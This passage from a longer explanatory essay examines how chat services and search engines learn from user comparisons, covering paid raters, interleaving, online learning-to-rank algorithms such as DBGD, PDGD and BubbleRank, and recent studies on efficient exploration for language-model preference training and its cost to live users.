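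OpenAI also has the technical means to avoid showing comparisons in sensitive conversations. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, on a system OpenAI was testing that checks each message and temporarily switches sensitive conversations to another model. OpenAI could use the same check to decide whether to show a second answer.

### Learning without live users

With paid raters, the service can run the whole learning loop before users see the new model:

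1. The company collects prompts, either from people it pays to write them or from past conversations it has permission to use.
2. The current model writes two answers to each, and the company can include answers that would be too risky for users.
3. A rater picks the better one, with time to check facts and a way to mark both as wrong.
4. The company updates the reward model and the chat model and starts again with fresh answers from the updated model.

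The last step keeps the comparisons close to what the current model writes. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described a version of this loop in which they updated their models with new comparisons about once a week.

Raters are cheap for simple questions. At 150 seconds per pair and £9 an hour, which Cooper and Zafiroglu paid some respondents, the 9,600 comparisons for the near tie would cost £3,600. A pharmacist charges much more but would catch the warfarin mistake. Exploration also places a burden on raters, and *Human Participants in AI Research* (McKee, 2023) found that fewer than one in four papers with original human data at two major AI conferences gave details of ethical review, consent or pay. But raters know that the answers are being tested, so they don't act on bad advice such as taking ibuprofen with warfarin.

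Logged data allow a company to evaluate a new model on past conversations without showing anyone its answers. The company needs a record of each prompt $x_i$, the answer $y_i$ that the old model gave, how likely the old model was to give it and some outcome $r_i$, such as a thumbs-up. It then estimates how well the new model would have done by giving more weight to answers that the new model is more likely to write:

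$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_i|x_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i|x_i)}\, r_i$$

This works when the two models are similar. If the old model gave a certain kind of answer once in 100,000 tries and the new one would give it half the time, each logged example gets a weight of 50,000. A log of a million conversations would contain only about ten of them, so the estimate would depend on ten people's reactions. Long answers make this worse. If the new model is 2% more likely to write each of 400 word fragments, the whole answer gets a weight of about 2,750. If the old model never gave a particular answer, its logs contain no information about how users would react to it.

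The company can test any answer on simulated users, either by fitting a model to past choices or by instructing a language model to act as a judge, and can collect as many choices as it wants. Both Xie and colleagues and Chen and colleagues tested their exploration methods this way. But if people chose the reassuring warfarin answer 70% of the time, a simulator fitted to their choices will also choose it about 70% of the time, and a million simulated choices will only make the company more certain, mistakenly, that the reassuring answer is better.

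Opt-in testers are real users who have agreed to take the risk. The service would tell them that some answers may be worse, let them exclude topics such as health, and show exploratory answers only to them. OpenAI announced an opt-in testing phase after withdrawing a faulty update in April 2025. But volunteers may differ from other users, and answers that please enthusiasts may not suit people who rarely use a chatbot. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, daily users were more likely to give thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, and people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to write comments.

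### What raters can't know

Critics of this approach reply that raters don't have the user's goals. A rater can check the arithmetic in an answer about whether to accept a job offer, but doesn't know how much the commute matters to the user. The rater's pick may reflect what a typical person would want, or what the company told raters to favor. Adding raters doesn't help, because none of them has to live with the decision.

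A partial solution is to let users report problems with ordinary answers and have raters compare the alternatives. Cooper and Zafiroglu describe an example from the development of GPT-4. OpenAI took answers that ChatGPT users had flagged as not factual, added labeled comparisons, and trained reward models that reduced GPT-4's tendency to make things up. The users supplied real prompts and real failures without having to read a second answer. This method finds only mistakes that people notice, so it would miss the warfarin error. It also can't reveal that users would have preferred something the model never offered them.

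### The untested default

The strongest reply is that avoiding experiments doesn't avoid risk. If the service shows everyone answer B without ever trying A, every user loses 0.5 points, and nobody consented to that either. *Terracotta*, a paper about a tool for classroom experiments, argues that a teacher who tries something new on a whole class exposes students to the same risk of inferior treatment as a controlled experiment would, but learns less. In a 2015 post for the Petrie-Flom Center, a health-law center at Harvard, Meyer argued that running an A/B test without consent is sometimes more ethical than following one's intuition and imposing one option on everyone.

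In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) tested whether people judge a randomized test of two policies the same way they judge either policy alone. Across 16 studies, 5,873 participants read about decisions such as a hospital director's plan to reduce infections by printing safety steps on doctors' badges or on posters. In the first study, participants rated the appropriateness of the badges 3.93 on a five-point scale and the posters 4.35, but rated a randomized test of the two only 2.74. In the four experiments where the researchers coded written comments, 18% of those who read about a test complained that patients hadn't consented or been told. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a single policy did, although its patients hadn't consented either.

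Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, dispute the interpretation that people object to experiments themselves. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts, 60% will object to an experiment that randomly assigns them a dessert containing one or the other, even if nobody objects to experiments. For seven of the nine scenarios, they estimated how each person would rate the policy that person found less acceptable. These ratings averaged 3.44, about the same as the 3.48 for the experiment. They consider the other two scenarios flawed. In the hospital scenario, for example, only the description of the experiment reveals that the director is withholding a safety measure from some patients. Meyer and colleagues deny that their analysis had a problem.

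Later work hasn't settled the argument. In a paper featured in *Is randomization repugnant?* (2020), Heck, Chabris and colleagues had the same people rate the policies and the experiment, and again found that some people who approved of both policies objected to the experiment. Mazar and colleagues later called the effect neither generalizable nor robust. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli replied in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* (2023) that Mazar's group had itself replicated the original result.

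Even if people's objections are inconsistent, that doesn't justify every comparison. Meyer and colleagues defend tests in which neither option is known to be inferior, a condition that two ordinary samples from the same model usually meet. They acknowledge that many ethicists would reject a trial that gives some patients a treatment known to be worse than standard care. Planned exploration is harder to classify, because the service expects one answer to be weaker but isn't sure. In the earlier Thompson sampling example, the weaker-looking candidate had about a 31% chance of being the better one. Those odds may be acceptable for a wedding toast, but few patients would accept them for advice about a drug interaction.

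Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that a company can make an experiment acceptable by leaving out options people would object to even outside an experiment. For a chat service, this would mean checking both answers before a user sees either. This is much like the strictest safety rule described earlier. Pharmacists could do this for common questions about warfarin, but no company can have an expert check every new answer while the user waits.

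## What experiments on search users showed

Search engine developers can't have an expert check every page of results either, and they have long compared rankings on live users. Those comparisons show how to find out which ranking people prefer without making their results much worse. The evidence on algorithms that learn a ranking from clicks is less direct, because researchers commonly test them on simulated users.

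### Merging two rankings into one list

Interleaving tests two rankings by merging them into a single list. Suppose the current ranking for a query is P, Q, R, S, T and an experimental one is R, U, P, V, Q. For every two slots, a coin toss decides which ranking picks first, and each then adds its highest result that isn't already on the list. If the current ranking wins every toss, users see this list:

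| Slot | Result | Supplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | Current ranking |
| 2 | R | Experimental ranking |
| 3 | Q | Current ranking |
| 4 | U | Experimental ranking |
| 5 | S | Current ranking |

If a user clicks R and U, the experimental ranking gets two credits and the current one gets none, so the experimental ranking wins this search. It gets the credit for R even though the current ranking also had R, in third place. Chen and Frazier describe a simpler rule, in which the ranking that supplied the first clicked result wins.

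The coin tosses keep the test fair by preventing either ranking from always picking first. Simulations often assume that users look at the first slot every time, the second slot half the time, the third slot a third of the time, and so on. Under that assumption, a ranking that always picked first would get about twice as much attention as the other.

If U and V are useless, a full switch to the experimental ranking puts them in slots 2 and 4, so under the same assumption a user looks at 0.75 useless results per search. In the merged list, U falls to slot 3 or 4 and V appears only half the time, in slot 5, so the figure falls to 0.39. An A/B test that switches only half of the users averages 0.38, about the same as interleaving. Interleaving spreads the exposure evenly across users, and it saves them from bad results mainly by needing fewer searches.

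In *How Does Clickthrough Data Reflect Retrieval Quality?*, Radlinski, Kurup and Joachims (2008) found that none of the eight absolute usage measures they tried on arXiv's search engine reliably reflected ranking quality. Both of their interleaved tests gave accurate and consistent results. *Testing rankers by interleaving search results* (2008), a blog post about the study, reports their main explanation, that interleaving gives searchers the easier task of expressing a relative preference.

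Interleaving can need far fewer searches than an A/B test, as a made-up case shows. Suppose both rankings find the right page for 57% of searches, only the current one finds it for 3%, and only the experimental one for 5%. Users click the right page whenever they see it. An A/B test needs about 9,100 searches to separate the resulting click rates of 60% and 62%, by the same 95% rule of thumb as before. An interleaved test that ignores pages both rankings found has a winner in only 8% of searches, but the experimental ranking wins five out of eight of them. The test needs about 58 searches with a winner, or about 720 searches in total.

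The saving depends on how the test assigns credit. If it credited each shared page to whichever ranking happened to pick it, the coin tosses would add noise and raise the total to about 6,200. Chapelle, Joachims and colleagues (2012) worked on this problem in *Large Scale Validation and Analysis of Interleaved Search Evaluation*. They used data from two major commercial search engines and a search system for scientific literature to show how to learn rules for crediting clicks that make interleaving more sensitive.

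### Learning a ranking from clicks

In 2009, Yue and Joachims turned interleaving into a learning algorithm called Dueling Bandit Gradient Descent, or DBGD. The search engine scores each document with a weighted sum of features, such as how often the query's words appear in it. For each search, DBGD does the following:

1. It makes a variation of the current ranker by changing the weights in a random direction.
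2. It ranks the documents with both sets of weights and shows the user an interleaved list.
3. If the clicks favor the variation, it moves the current weights a small step in that direction. Otherwise, it leaves them alone.

Directions that improve the ranking win more often than directions that damage it, so the weights gradually move toward what users prefer. This is slow because a random direction is almost always a poor guess. One standard Yahoo dataset has 700 features, and with that many weights, only about 3% of a typical random step lies along the direction that would help most.

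Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2018), in *Differentiable Unbiased Online Learning to Rank*, replaced the random variations with random lists. Their algorithm is called Pairwise Differentiable Gradient Descent, or PDGD:

1. The ranker scores every candidate document and converts the scores into probabilities, so that each extra point multiplies a document's odds by about 2.7.
2. It fills the list from the top by drawing documents with those probabilities, without repeats.
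3. After the user clicks, it infers that the user prefers each clicked document to every unclicked one above it and to the first unclicked one below.
4. It weights each inferred preference to correct for position. If $R$ is the list shown and $R^*$ is the same list with the two documents swapped, the weight is

$$\rho = \frac{P(R^*)}{P(R)+P(R^*)}$$

5. It adjusts the ranker so that the preferred document is more likely to come first next time.

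If there are only two documents, with scores of 2 and 0, the ranker puts the first on top 88% of the time. A preference inferred from that usual order gets a weight of 0.12, and one inferred from the reverse order gets 0.88. The two orders therefore have equal influence overall, so the first document gets no advantage from usually being on top.

Oosterhuis and de Rijke prove that, on average, the updates push every pair of documents in the direction users prefer. *Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2020) describes this as only partial unbiasedness, because the sum over all pairs can still be wrong when the direction for each pair is right.

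PDGD is the search equivalent of ordinary sampling, because it gives no bonus to documents it has little data on. The draw depends only on the gaps between scores, although Oosterhuis and de Rijke say PDGD explores more on queries where the ranker is uncertain. Two documents with equal scores will keep trading places even after a million clicks have shown they are equally good.

### How the method of exploring changes what users see

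Oosterhuis and de Rijke compared PDGD with DBGD, with a version of DBGD that tests many variations at once, and with an earlier method by Hofmann, Whiteson and de Rijke that inserts randomly chosen documents into the current ranking. They used five public datasets in which human judges had rated how relevant each document was to each query. Simulated users clicked according to these ratings. The least discriminating users clicked 40% of the irrelevant documents they looked at and 90% of the best ones.

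Every ranker learned for 10,000 searches, and the researchers repeated each run 125 times. They scored the top ten results using nDCG, which reaches 1 when the most relevant documents come first. They also added up the scores of the lists users saw during learning, giving more weight to early searches. The averages in the table are those totals divided by the largest possible total. The table covers the least discriminating users on two datasets, from Yahoo and the search engine Istella.

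| Method (linear rankers) | Yahoo, final ranker | Yahoo, lists shown during learning | Istella, final ranker | Istella, lists shown during learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBGD | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| DBGD with many variations | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Random insertion | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| PDGD | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.37 |

On the Yahoo data, random insertion produced a final ranker nearly as good as PDGD's, but during learning it showed users much worse lists than PDGD did. Its lists were even worse than DBGD's, although DBGD ended up with a worse ranker. The quality of the lists users see during learning therefore depends heavily on how a service explores, as well as on how much it learns. Oosterhuis and de Rijke attribute the worse lists to the random documents. The comparison is somewhat unfair to random insertion, because they tuned it for the best final ranker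 and not for the lists users saw during learning.

These results favor ordinary sampling over blind experimentation. They don't test it against planned exploration such as RUCB or XPO.

Using past data to choose which variations to test can introduce bias. According to Oosterhuis and de Rijke, Hofmann and colleagues also tried a version of DBGD that tested only the variations that looked promising from earlier clicks. It learned faster at first, but the bias then made the ranker steadily worse.

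More capable models showed users worse results during learning. On a dataset from Microsoft's Bing, a neural network trained with PDGD needed 3,000 to 20,000 searches, depending on how noisy the clicks were, to catch up with the simple weighted sum, which it then overtook. On the Istella data, simulated users looking for one particular page saw lists that scored an average of 0.20 with the neural network and 0.35 with the weighted sum.

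### Learning live or learning from logs

A search engine can avoid showing untested rankings by learning from the clicks it already has. In *To Model or to Intervene*, Jagerman, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2019) made what they believe is the first direct comparison of this approach with learning live from users. They trained a starting ranker on 1% of the queries in the Yahoo data, then simulated a million searches for each of ten kinds of user. PDGD started from this ranker and learned live. The log-based methods learned from clicks on the starting ranker's lists, and the researchers gave them the exact probability that users would look at each position.

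Log-based methods correct for position by dividing each click by the chance that the user looked at that slot. If users look at slot 10 a tenth of the time, a click there counts ten times as much as a click at the top. The ten kinds of user differed in how quickly their attention fell as they moved down the page, whether they ever looked past the tenth result, and how closely their clicks matched relevance. The "near-random" users clicked 40% of the irrelevant documents they looked at and only 60% of the perfectly relevant ones.

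As expected, learning live made the lists worse at first. PDGD's lists became considerably better than the starting ranker's within 1,000 searches when clicks were perfect, within 2,000 when they were moderately noisy, and within 21,000 when they were near-random. Even with near-random clicks, the bad period lasted for only about 2% of the million searches. But the starting ranker had been trained on only 1% of the training queries and left a lot of room for improvement. A chat service that already runs a good model has less to gain, so its users might have to wait much longer for the benefit.

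Learning from logs never showed anyone an untested list while collecting clicks, and it produced the best ranker of all when there was little bias and noise. But when clicks were nearly random and users looked at every page of results, it produced a ranker worse than the one it started from, even after a million searches. This surprised the researchers, because the conditions met every assumption behind the method. Learning from logs also did worse than PDGD whenever attention fell steeply down the page. In that setting, users looked at slot 10 only 1% of the time, so each click there counted a hundred times, and a few accidental clicks could distort the result. A company that avoids live exploration can therefore still harm users when it deploys what it has learned.

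Live learning clearly outperformed learning from logs when users never looked past the tenth result. The logs then contained no clicks on lower documents, however good they were, while PDGD's random draws moved some of them up to where users could see them. The log-based methods made up part of the difference when the researchers deployed the latest ranker every 200,000 searches and collected new clicks on its lists. Redeploying involves no deliberate exploration, yet when clicks had little noise, one such method showed users better lists than PDGD did. When clicks were near-random, redeploying made things worse because users were shown the lists from each bad ranker.

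Jagerman and colleagues found no sign that learning live needs fewer clicks. When the two approaches reached similar quality, they had used similar numbers of searches. The researchers suspect this is because PDGD uses each click once, while the log-based methods go over their data many times. If so, the result may not apply to a service that both explores and reuses its data. *Unifying Online and Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (2020) later proposed a method that does both. It learns from logs but accounts for changes the company made to its rankings while collecting the logs, and in partly simulated tests it benefited greatly from such changes.

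### Swapping neighbors

A more cautious way to explore is to keep a trusted list and make only small changes to it. *BubbleRank* (Li, Kveton and colleagues, 2018) starts from the list an existing search engine produces for one query. On odd-numbered searches, the algorithm pairs results 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on down the page, and tosses a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap them. On even-numbered searches, it does the same with 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on. When a user clicks one result in a pair and not the other, the clicked one gains a point. Once one result is far enough ahead, the algorithm fixes the order of that pair.

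Each result stays within one place of its position in the current trusted list, so with ten results, swapping can put at most five pairs in the wrong order. Li and colleagues prove that, with high probability, no list users see has more than five misordered pairs beyond those in the original list. This limit applies to each list, not to the total across lists.

To test it, Li and colleagues fitted models of user behavior to click logs from the search engine Yandex and simulated up to 5 million searches for each of 100 frequent queries. They counted how often each algorithm broke the five-pair limit in its first 100 searches.

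| Algorithm | Lists over the limit in the first 100 searches |
|---|---|
| BubbleRank | 0 |
| CascadeKL-UCB | 23 to 24 |
| BatchRank | 60 to 83 |
| TopRank | 57 to 84 |

The ranges cover three models of how users click. BatchRank and TopRank did so badly because they start by shuffling the whole list, which averages out the advantage of the top slots. BubbleRank lost fewer clicks than either early on, but more over the full 5 million searches because it can only improve the list one swap at a time.

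BubbleRank is cautious, so it needs many clicks to learn. With the confidence setting that Li and colleagues use in their theory and a horizon of 5 million searches, it needs at least 247 clicks to fix the order of a pair, even if every click favors the same result. It needs about 4,300 if the better result gets 62% of the clicks, compared with 63 by the simple rule of thumb. It is also slow to move up good results near the bottom, because few people look there. In another simulation, Li and colleagues put the best result last, and each time they halved the chance that users looked there, BubbleRank's regret roughly doubled.

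### From results pages to chat answers

The experiments suggest that exploration can do very little harm to live users, but several features of a results page help keep it small. A user can judge a result from its title and a line or two of text. If that comes to 40 words, a useless result wastes about ten seconds of reading, and clicking on it wastes a few more before the user returns to a list that still contains the good results. By contrast, the second answer in the earlier example takes 75 seconds to read, and a user who accepts the wrong answer may never look at the other again.

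Interleaving also gets its information from clicks people would have made anyway, while a chat service that shows two answers interrupts the user to ask for a judgment. The service can't avoid this by splicing the answers together, because an explanation of a tax form might follow two incompatible methods if its paragraphs alternated between two models. Splicing could work when the answer is a list, though most answers aren't. If someone asks for ten gift ideas, two models could supply alternate ideas, and the service could credit the model whose idea the user asks about next.

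Search engines also choose among documents that already exist. In the Istella data, each query has about 315 candidates on average. PDGD initially treats them all alike, so each has about a 3% chance of appearing in the first list of ten. A language model, by contrast, may write the best answer once in 100,000 tries. PDGD's success is therefore good evidence for ordinary sampling when the current model already produces the better answers fairly often, but it provides little evidence about the rare answers for which advocates of planned exploration want a bonus.

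BubbleRank is even harder to apply to chat models. It learns a ranking for each query separately, from thousands of searches for the same words, while a chat service seldom sees the same prompt twice. It also assumes that small changes are safe. That is reasonable for swapping the third and fourth search results, but small changes to text aren't always safe. Deleting the word "not" from an answer about warfarin and ibuprofen, for example, reverses the advice.

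## How many comparisons exploration saves in language-model experiments

To settle whether chat services need planned exploration, researchers need experiments in which a language model writes the answers. Results from search aren't enough. Ideally, researchers would train the same model several times, each time on the same number of choices, and change only how they pick each pair of answers to show. Most published experiments change other things too, and nearly all use simulated choices.

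### Google DeepMind's tenfold saving

The boldest claim comes from Google DeepMind. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a Gemma language model with nine billion parameters on 200,000 prompts about subjects such as writing, coding and science. For each prompt, the method under test produced two answers and a simulator picked one. The simulator was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model, and trained on real people's choices. It scored both answers and chose between them by the Bradley–Terry model. The researchers grouped prompts into batches of 64 and compared four methods:

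| Method | Who writes the answers | When the model changes | How the pair is chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The original model | Once, after all the choices | Two random samples |
| Periodic | The latest retrained model | Every 25,600 choices | Two random samples |
| Online | The current model | Every 64 choices | Two of 16 samples, at random |
| Information-directed | The current model | Every 64 choices | The two of 16 samples whose comparison is most uncertain |

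To measure uncertainty, the information-directed method adds 100 small neural networks to the reward model. They start with different random weights and learn from the same choices, so their predictions tend to differ more for unfamiliar kinds of answers than for familiar ones. Sixteen sampled answers form 120 possible pairs. For each pair, every network predicts the chance that the first answer would be chosen, and the method shows the pair whose predictions have the highest variance.

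This rule distinguishes pairs that the networks agree are close from pairs they disagree about. If all 100 networks give the first answer a 50% chance, the variance is zero, and the choice provides little information. If half of them predict 90% and the other half 10%, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.16. One prompt was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." Random sampling wastes some comparisons on near-duplicates, as the user on OpenAI's forum complained. But at most one answer in the informative pair can be right, so a live user would have seen at least one wrong answer.

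Asghari and colleagues measured each trained model's win rate, which is the average chance that the simulator would pick its answer over the original model's on 1,000 new prompts. With fewer than 20,000 choices, information-directed exploration matched the win rate that the offline method reached with 200,000. They also project that a million choices would match a billion offline, a thousandfold saving. This is an extrapolation. For each method, they fitted a curve of the form

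$$w(n) = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

where $w$ is the win rate after $n$ choices, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. To reach a billion choices, the offline curve has to hold for 5,000 times as many choices as there were training prompts. The projection is also sensitive to the fitted exponents. For the saving to grow from 10 at 20,000 choices to 1,000 at a million, $b$ must be about 2.2 times as large for the exploring method as for the offline one. If the true ratio were 1.8, the saving at a million choices would be about 230.

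### What choosing the pair contributes

The tenfold saving has at least two causes, and only one of them is relevant to the dispute between planned exploration and ordinary sampling. Another cause is that the online method compares answers from a model that improves after every batch, while the offline method keeps comparing answers from the original model. A service can get the benefit of an improving model with ordinary sampling.

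Earlier versions of the online method improved for a while and then collapsed. The training signal for each answer is its predicted chance of beating the other answer, minus one half, so an answer with a 70% chance gets 0.2 and the other gets −0.2. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant, which they call an affirmative nudge, to every signal. Both the online and the information-directed methods use it.

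The relevant comparison is therefore between these two methods, which both draw 16 answers from the current model and update at the same pace. They differ in how they choose the pair and in the final layers of the reward model, which are larger in the information-directed version, though larger layers didn't help the other methods. Asghari and colleagues plot the win rates of both and report large gains from exploration, but they don't state how many choices it saves over the online method. The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review, likewise concludes that online updating alone helps, but less than online updating with exploration.

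The two savings multiply. If continuous updating had cut the number of choices by a factor of four, choosing informative pairs would account for a further factor of 2.5. Comparing against the periodic method can't separate the two savings at 20,000 choices, because that method first updates after 25,600.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers kept the language model fixed and varied how pairs were chosen. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, used Gemini Nano, a small model, to write the answers and trained only a reward model. In the final test, Nano wrote 100 answers to each prompt and the reward model picked one. They compared four ways of choosing pairs during learning:

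- Passive exploration shows two random samples from Nano.
- Boltzmann exploration generates 100 candidates and favors those with high predicted rewards, without considering uncertainty.
- Infomax shows the two candidates whose comparison is most uncertain, as the information-directed method later did.
- Double Thompson sampling draws two reward models at random from a set of ten and shows the favorite of each, redrawing if they agree.

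Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many comparisons to reach the win rate that passive exploration reached with 30,000. But passive exploration is a weak version of ordinary sampling here, because Nano, which writes the answers, never improves. Only 1% of random pairs contain two answers from Nano's best tenth, yet in the final test the reward model has to pick the best of 100 answers.

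Boltzmann exploration is a fairer stand-in because favoring candidates in proportion to $e^{r/\beta}$ approximates sampling from the KL-regularized model from earlier sections. Double Thompson sampling also beat this method, by what Dwaracherla and colleagues call a large margin. Better average predictions don't seem to explain the difference, since the single reward model and the set of ten were about equally accurate on individual comparisons. This is good evidence that uncertainty estimates can help, at least when the model writing the candidates doesn't change.

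Infomax did very well early but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. The researchers suggest that it kept gathering information about answers already known to be poor. This may matter less in the 2026 experiment, where the model that writes the candidates keeps improving, but Asghari and colleagues don't report a comparison with double Thompson sampling there.

### When the advantage disappears

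In *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared planned exploration with ordinary sampling, with the model learning continuously in both cases. They trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize posts, using a reward model to make the choices. Their method, SEA, draws reward models at random from a set, much as double Thompson sampling does. SEA needed a fifth to a half as many comparisons as ordinary sampling to reach various win rates.

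Part of this saving comes from SEA also training the language model on choices simulated by its own reward models. Liu and colleagues therefore tested several partial versions of SEA on the smallest model. Two of these trained the same components and produced their final answers in the same way, but chose pairs differently, and the one with planned exploration did better.

Other exploration methods did less well in the same study. XPO, which adds a novelty bonus to training, improved the final result slightly on the smallest model but fell short on the larger ones. Active Preference Learning (APL) saved many comparisons on the smallest model and almost none on the largest.

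*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also found little benefit from APL. The researchers trained four models with between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters to be helpful, to avoid harm or to follow instructions, and used several reward models and versions of GPT-5 as judges. APL did not consistently improve win rates over random pairs, and each update took about 20 times as long. The researchers suggest that a modern model's own samples are already varied enough to learn from, as defenders of ordinary sampling argue.

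Their result doesn't rule out that SEA or double Thompson sampling could reduce the number of comparisons needed, because APL chooses comparisons by a different criterion. It first selects the prompts on which the model's answers are least predictable, then shows the pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward. A large predicted difference may mean that the model can already predict which answer will win. APL also has no set of reward models whose disagreement could show where its predictions are uncertain. In some settings, there was also little learning to speed up. With one of the stronger judges, a 1.7-billion-parameter model beat its starting version only about 50% to 60% of the time, however the researchers chose the pairs.

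APL did prevent some failures. When Oh and colleagues used random pairs to train a two-billion-parameter Gemma model to avoid harm, its average score on general-knowledge and reasoning tests fell by 10 points with one judge and 12 with another. With APL, the score hardly changed. The averages fell because some runs collapsed, and the differences were much smaller for the other models.

These studies suggest that one well-designed method needs roughly two to five times fewer comparisons on fairly small models, but they don't show that choosing pairs deliberately is generally better than drawing them at random.

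### Live users and paid raters

A method that needs fewer comparisons can still show worse answers to the people who make them. Liu and colleagues distinguish learning from live users, where the quality of every displayed answer matters, from learning from paid raters, where only the final model matters. With paid raters, a poor answer is harmless if the comparison is informative.

Liu and colleagues designed one version of their method for live users and another for raters. Both versions draw a reward model at random and show the answer it scores highest first. For live users, the second answer is the one scored highest by another randomly drawn reward model, so both answers have a reasonable chance of being the best. For raters, the second answer is the one whose comparison with the first is most uncertain. They also tested a third rule, which picks the pair with the most uncertain comparison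 regardless of the answers' quality.

The version for live users displayed the best answers but improved the trained model most slowly. The version for raters improved the model fastest. The rule that considered only uncertainty improved the model second fastest but displayed the worst answers.

That last rule is very similar to the one Google DeepMind used to get its tenfold saving in comparisons. Asghari and colleagues scored only the trained model, so the answers displayed during training may have been worse. Liu and colleagues didn't compare the three rules with ordinary sampling, so their experiment doesn't show how much worse those answers would be than a service's usual ones.

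The number of comparisons saved has to be weighed against the loss each one causes the people who see it. If planned exploration needs a fifth as many comparisons, it still causes more total loss when each informative pair causes over five times the loss of an ordinary one. In the earlier example, showing B and C has exactly five times the strong regret of showing A and B, and about four times the expected chosen-answer loss.

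But faster learning also benefits users who are shown only one answer. Suppose a service shows pairs on 1% of prompts, and the choices lead to a model whose answers are 0.1 points better. Ordinary sampling needs 20,000 comparisons, and planned exploration needs 10,000. With ordinary sampling, the old model answers another million prompts, so users lose 100,000 points. Even if every planned pair has a strong regret of 1.25 and every ordinary pair only 0.25, planned exploration adds just 7,500 points of regret.

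This benefit depends on how soon the company can use the choices. With ten million prompts a day, either method would finish collecting within five hours. If the company updates its model once a week, users get the same new model on the same day either way, and planned exploration only adds the 7,500 points. The saving is more valuable for unusual kinds of prompts, because choices on them arrive more slowly.

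### The cost of showing two different answers

A tutoring benchmark measures the displayed answers directly. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026) had a language model answer questions in six teaching styles: a rigorous prover, a tutor who works through examples, a Socratic guide, a teacher who uses analogies, a concise cheat sheet and a patient step-by-step coach. Each of 350 simulated students asked 24 questions and, for each question, chose between two displayed answers in different styles.

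Another language model simulated the students using written profiles. To check it, two of the researchers judged 204 comparisons. The simulated student agreed with one researcher on 74% of the comparisons and with the other on 73%, while the two researchers agreed with each other on 70%.

The service never changes the language model that writes the answers. It learns which styles a student likes, using features of the question, the student's earlier picks and the choices of previous students. Because it has to show two different styles, it incurs some strong regret even when it knows the student's tastes perfectly. The lowest possible cost comes from showing the best style beside the second best. Adding up the gaps between them gives the cost floor

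$$G_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(u_t^{*} - u_t^{(2)}\right)$$

where $u_t^{*}$ and $u_t^{(2)}$ are the utilities of the best and second-best answers to question $t$. Puech and colleagues call any regret above this floor excess regret. Their method, CODuel, removed 48%, 44% and 46% of the excess regret of random pairs in three groups of new students.

The table converts their results to average strong regret per question, in the same units as answers A, B and C. (Puech and colleagues add the two displayed answers' gaps instead of averaging them, and they rescale the utilities.)

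| How the pair is chosen | Eight written profiles | Combinations of traits | Combinations with added quirks |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.47 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| CODuel | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Best linear rule for each student, found in hindsight | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| The two best answers every time | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

Once the floor is included, CODuel reduces the total by only 34% to 36%, and more than a third of what remains is unavoidable as long as the service keeps showing pairs. A service could avoid the floor by showing the best answer alone once it is confident about a student's tastes, but it would then stop learning from that student's comparisons. The floor matters less for students who read both answers and choose by the Bradley–Terry model. When the service shows the two best answers, weak regret is zero and the expected chosen-answer loss is at most about 0.24 points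 per question.

Before choosing a pair, CODuel estimates how much the student's pick would improve the pairs it shows later in the session, and it accepts a weaker pair if the expected improvement is large enough. Puech and colleagues compared this planned exploration with always showing the two styles that currently look best. On the students they used for development, planning reduced excess regret by only 0.5%, which was not statistically significant.

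Learning from previous students helped much more than planning. A version that learned about each student only from that student's own picks had 30% to 35% more excess regret. Planning may have added little because all six styles were always available and the second slot had to contain a different style from the first, so the service kept learning about alternatives without a special rule. A chat model that almost never writes the best answer lacks this advantage.

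### Who made the choices

At least two studies have tested adaptive choice of pairs with real people. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean and colleagues, 2025) asked participants to make 10 comparisons about food or 20 between images. Some participants followed their own tastes, and others played an assigned character. The study compared its method, UserAlign, with random selection and another method, without telling participants which was which. Puech and colleagues note that it reports the quality of the final answer and the number of comparisons, but not the total regret of the displayed pairs.

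Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake (2026), in *CUPID in the Model Zoo*, ran a study in which 51 participants each looked for a suitable model among several existing ones. Participants wrote their own prompts and compared pairs of answers. The models were chosen either by CUPID, which favors models that seem promising or whose suitability is uncertain, or by a method modeled on LMArena, a website where people compare language models. Participants then tried each method's winning model on new prompts and rated both without knowing which method had picked each one. CUPID's choices were cheaper and received comparable or better ratings for quality. But CUPID also uses prices and written comments, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of exploration.

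| Study | Who chose between answers | What the researchers scored |
|---|---|---|
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Simulator | Final answers only |
| Liu and colleagues | Simulator | Displayed answers and trained model |
| Asghari and colleagues | Simulator | Trained model only |
| Oh and colleagues | Reward models and GPT-5 judges | Trained model only |
| Puech and colleagues | Simulated students | Displayed answers |
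| Pădurean and colleagues | Study participants | Final answer only |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Study participants | Final choice of model only |

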